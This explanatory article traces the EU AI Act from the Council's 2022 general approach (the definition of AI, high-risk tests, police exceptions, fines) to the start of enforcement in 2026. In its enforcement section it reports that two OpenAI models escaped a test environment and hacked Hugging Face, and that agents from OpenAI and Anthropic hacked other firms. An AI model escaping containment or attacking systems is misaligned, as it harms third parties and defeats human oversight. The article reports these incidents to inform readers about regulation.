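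The recruitment firm is still the provider of a high-risk system, but a package of amendments postponed the rules for such systems until 2 December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The model company's duties therefore applied first, the reverse of what Slovenia had proposed. A firm building on the model can now complain to the AI Office if the model company's documentation is inadequate, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

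### Enforcement so far

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and require providers to reduce risks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission describes technical talks with providers as "a first tool of choice". The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has more than 125 employees, but its evaluation unit had only 36 when the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

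By then, two OpenAI models had already got out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as OpenAI confirmed in July. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was high time for providers to get their models under control. He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall them, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

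*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites Euronews as reporting that in October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other firms. Lawyers were disputing how far the Act reaches.

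## How did 27 governments reach one position by 6 December 2022?

The Council began discussing the AI Act in April 2021, when Portugal held the presidency, and three more presidencies redrafted it before ministers agreed. Most of the bargaining took place in the working party on telecommunications. The text then went to the ambassadors in Coreper and finally to the ministers, since only they could adopt a position.

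The presidency chooses which governments' comments to take up and decides when to ask for agreement. But it cannot impose a text, because a law of this kind needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

### What France handed over

France described its work in the Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2022), dated 16 May. Slovenia had redrafted only Articles 1 to 7, so France took on the other 78. It scheduled 11 working-party meetings between 11 January and 17 May, one jointly with justice and home affairs experts. The French drafters eased many duties on high-risk systems, such as those on data quality. They also exempted the smallest companies from setting up a quality management system, which they had identified as one of those companies' main costs.

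The report listed the issues that France had not settled:

- Some governments thought the definition of AI too broad to separate it from traditional software, and feared that the high-risk rules would catch harmless systems.
- Some doubted that enforcement would work if it was left mainly to national authorities.
- Governments disagreed about how tightly to restrict the police, and some wanted to know what "national security" covered.
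- Some wanted to limit the Commission's power to update the law.
- The drafters still had to remove possible conflicts with other EU laws, such as the GDPR.

Some governments had asked for a separate law or chapter on policing. The vast majority preferred to keep one law for everybody, but some of them wanted stricter bans and others wanted fewer limits on police use of AI. France presented its first complete redraft on 17 June, two weeks before its presidency ended.

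### The Czech timetable

The Czech presidency started with a policy options paper, which the working party debated on 5 July. Its first full redraft, officially the second compromise text, was ready for a meeting on 20 July. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Czech Presidency of EU Council wants to review European Commission's powers* shows that this draft dealt with most of the French list at once: the definition, the high-risk test, the Commission's powers, enforcement and national security. Governments had until 2 September to comment.

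The third draft came in parts, and the working party discussed it on 22 and 29 September. In the Council of the EU's *Third Presidency compromise text* (2022), the part covering Articles 30 to 85 is dated 23 September, the day after the first meeting. The presidency then asked governments to send written comments only on the points they felt most strongly about, and talked to some of them separately. According to the Council of the EU's cover note to the fourth draft, of 19 October, the presidency based the draft on those comments and talks. After two more meetings, on 25 October and 8 November, the presidency sent out the final text on 11 November, as Table.Media reported.

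### What counted as AI, and what counted as high-risk

The Commission had defined an AI system as software that uses one or more listed techniques and can, for "human-defined objectives", generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. According to the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, the list covered machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and statistical methods. The Czech drafters dropped the statistical methods and kept the rest. They also required a system to have "elements of autonomy" and to infer how to reach its objectives. Software that only follows rules written by people would fall outside the law.

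The change was smaller than it looked, because the explanatory recitals in the Council of the EU's general approach (document 14954/22) restored much of the statistics removed from the definition. The recitals give logistic regression and Bayesian estimation as examples of machine learning. Logistic regression was one of the techniques Axel Voss wanted to exclude in the Parliament.

The Commission also lost its power to change the list of techniques by delegated act, a measure that either the Parliament or the Council can veto. It could instead specify the techniques by implementing act, which a committee of national officials votes on. This change limited the Commission, as some governments had wanted, but also removed the Parliament's veto.

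The Council made a bigger change to the high-risk test. Under the Commission's draft, any system with a use listed in Annex III was high-risk. The general approach exempted a system if its output was "purely accessory" to the decision or action and therefore unlikely to cause a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Council added this exemption in response to the complaint about harmless systems. In July the Czech drafters had also wanted to consider how immediate a system's effect was, but the final test doesn't include that criterion.

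If an employer uses AI to handle job applications, a tool that translates foreign CVs for information, or files them, would probably be accessory. A tool that profiles applicants would normally remain high-risk, because under the recitals profiling should not typically count as accessory. A tool that scores each applicant for a manager to consider before deciding falls between these. If the manager nearly always follows the score, it is decisive, whatever the provider's instructions say. The general approach mentioned this tendency to over-rely on a system's output in its rules on human oversight, but it left the details of the accessory test to the Commission, which would have a year to specify them in an implementing act.

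### Social scoring and insurance

The Commission's proposed ban on social scoring covered only public authorities and those acting for them. In their general approach, the governments extended it to private companies, arguing that scoring by companies can also lead to discrimination and exclusion. The ban applied only if a score led to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to the person's behaviour. Credit scoring remained legal as a high-risk use. The governments also extended the ban on exploiting people made vulnerable by age or disability to cover those made vulnerable by their social or economic situation.

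Insurance was harder to settle. The Commission had not included it on its high-risk list. An earlier Council draft added it, the Czech presidency removed it, and the October draft restored "some specific use cases". PYMNTS, a payments news site, called it a heated topic and reported last-minute adjustments to the November text. The agreed text covered risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, because badly designed systems could exclude people from cover or discriminate against them. It exempted small insurers that built systems for their own use.

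### The police, defence and national security

The Commission's draft let the police use real-time facial recognition in public places for three purposes: to find particular victims of crime, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to trace suspects in serious crimes. The governments widened the second and third. They dropped the requirement that a threat be imminent and added threats to critical infrastructure. The Commission had limited the third purpose to 32 listed kinds of offence that carried at least three years in prison. The general approach added any other offence that carried at least five years under national law, and also let the police look for people who had a sentence to serve.

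The governments were stricter than the Commission in one respect. The Commission would have let the police start without authorisation in an emergency and request it during or after use. The general approach required them to request it during use and stop immediately if it was refused. Governments could also decline to allow the technology at all.

Other changes gave the police more room with high-risk systems:

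- Three uses left the high-risk list: detecting deepfakes, crime analytics and checking travel documents.
- Police, migration and border authorities no longer had to enter their systems in the EU database.
- The October draft extended to police and immigration authorities an exception from the rule that two people must check a biometric match.
- The police could try out a system on people without their consent if asking for it would have made the test impossible, as long as the test had no negative effect on those people.

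The Council said it made these changes because of law enforcement's particular needs and the confidentiality of operational data. The October draft restored the word "remote" to "remote biometric identification", which an earlier draft had dropped, to clarify whether the rules covered fingerprint identification.

The Commission's proposal had excluded AI "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". The Council's general approach excluded military, defence and national security uses, whether by a public body or a private company. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reported that a number of member states wanted this. The legal argument was that the EU treaties leave national security to governments alone, and that international law is the better framework for military AI.

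The exclusion depended on use. If an intelligence service passed a system on to the police, the police would have to make sure it complied with the Act. A system sold for both intelligence and police work would have to comply from the start. But an intelligence service that used a system made for the police would have no duties under the Act. The general approach did not define national security, although some governments had asked for clarification.

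### The AI Board and the fines

The Commission's draft proposed a European AI Board made up of national supervisory authorities and the EU's data protection supervisor, chaired by the Commission. France added independent experts. The Czech presidency removed them and gave each government one representative with a three-year term. The Commission could attend but not vote, and outside groups would have a permanent subgroup.

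The Czechs also meant the Board to address some governments' concern that national authorities lacked the expertise to enforce the law. The Board, EU testing facilities and a central pool of experts would support those authorities, which would remain responsible for enforcement.

The governments kept the Commission's top fine for banned practices, €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. To keep fines proportionate, they set lower ceilings for small and medium-sized firms, including start-ups, at 3% of turnover for banned practices and 2% for most other breaches. The maximum fine for a banned practice by a start-up with a turnover of €5 million fell from €30 million to €150,000. The October draft also took four more criteria for setting fines from the GDPR.

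### The ambassadors and the ministers

The ambassadors considered the AI Act on 18 November and "unanimously agreed" to pass on the Czech text without changes, according to the Council of the EU's 25 November note to ministers.

The governments agreed unanimously to send the text to ministers, but this did not mean that they all liked every part of it. Germany supported the text but saw "some need for improvements" in its statement, the only one recorded under this item in the Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2022). It referred to written comments it had made on 8 November and expected the negotiators to consider them carefully in the talks with the Parliament. Ministers received the same statement as the Council of the EU's *Statement by Germany* (2022).

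Other governments could do the same, since a general approach is only a starting point for talks. The Czech drafts also made agreement easier by leaving difficult details to later implementing acts. These would settle what "purely accessory" meant, how the rules applied to general-purpose AI and how supervised test schemes would run, and governments would have another vote on each.

Agence Europe reported that the Council had adopted its position on 18 November. The report was premature, although the ambassadors had left the ministers little to do. The ministers adopted the general approach on 6 December, at a meeting chaired by Ivan Bartoš, the Czech deputy prime minister for digitalisation. In the Council of the EU's press release, *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), Bartoš called the approach "a delicate balance" between encouraging innovation and respecting fundamental rights.

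### Was the balance right?

The law firm article *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2022) judged the Council's text broadly "more business-friendly" than the Commission's. Besides narrowing the scope and lowering fines, the Council's text gave companies more ways to try out products. In a regulatory sandbox, a test scheme supervised by national authorities, a company that followed the agreed plan in good faith could not be fined. A provider could also test many high-risk systems on real people outside a sandbox for up to 12 months, if the authority didn't object to its plan within 30 days. The people involved normally had to consent, and the system's decisions had to be ones that could be reversed or disregarded. Companies would also have 36 months to prepare for the law, instead of the 24 in the Commission's text.

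Industry groups still wanted further changes. On 30 November, BusinessEurope (2022), the employers' federation, praised the decisions on the definition and the high-risk test but was "still gravely troubled" by the overall direction. Bitkom (2022) said the Council had improved crucial aspects of the draft but warned that focusing too much on risks could slow AI development in Europe.

The general approach met few of the demands that campaign groups had made during the year. The groups wanted people affected by AI to have a right to complain. The governments let anyone who suspected a breach complain to the national market surveillance authority, but the authority only had to handle the complaint under its usual procedures. The groups also wanted a full ban on facial recognition in public places, but the governments widened the exceptions that allowed it. They wanted a ban on predictive policing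 too, but the governments left it legal as a high-risk use.

The exemption from the database is probably the hardest change to defend. The database was meant to let the public see which high-risk systems were in use, and people have little chance of finding that out for themselves in policing and migration. Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold operational details but a weaker reason for a full exemption, since an entry could show that a type of system exists without revealing how or where the police use it.

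### Where the Council and the Parliament stood

*AI Act Synopsis* (Smiljanic and Block, 2023) contains the Commission's, the Council's and the Parliament's texts side by side. The Parliament's column would have been empty at the end of 2022, because the Parliament had not yet voted on a text. The co-rapporteurs' draft report and the compromise amendments give some idea of the position it was moving towards.

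| Issue | Council, 6 December 2022 | Parliament, end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Machine learning and logic- or knowledge-based systems | Undecided |
| High-risk test | Listed uses, unless the output is purely accessory | Undecided |
| Police use of real-time facial recognition in public | Allowed, with wider exceptions | Undecided; members of several groups wanted a complete ban |
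| Predictive policing | Allowed as high-risk | Ban proposed in the draft report |
| Life and health insurance | High-risk | High-risk in the draft report |
| People affected by AI | Can complain to an authority | Chapter on remedies in the draft report |
| Top fine | €30 million or 6%; 3% for small firms | €40 million or 7% in an October compromise |
| EU-level body | Board of national representatives | Undecided between a board and an office |
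| General-purpose AI | Duties start after a Commission act | Undecided |

### What became of the high-risk rules

The final 2024 law still exempted harmless systems but replaced the words "purely accessory" with more specific conditions. Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk rules if, for example, it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares for an assessment that a person will make. The Council's presumption about profiling became a firm rule, so a tool that profiles job applicants is always high-risk. Providers who rely on the exemption must also document their reasons and register the system.

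In 2022 the Council asked for companies to have 36 months to prepare, but the law at first gave them 24 months for most of the high-risk rules, as the Commission had proposed. The rules for uses such as recruitment were therefore due to apply in August 2026. The Commission then proposed a delay, arguing that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready. Amendments adopted in 2026 moved the date for these uses to 2 December 2027, which is 40 months after the law entered into force and four months more than the Council had requested.
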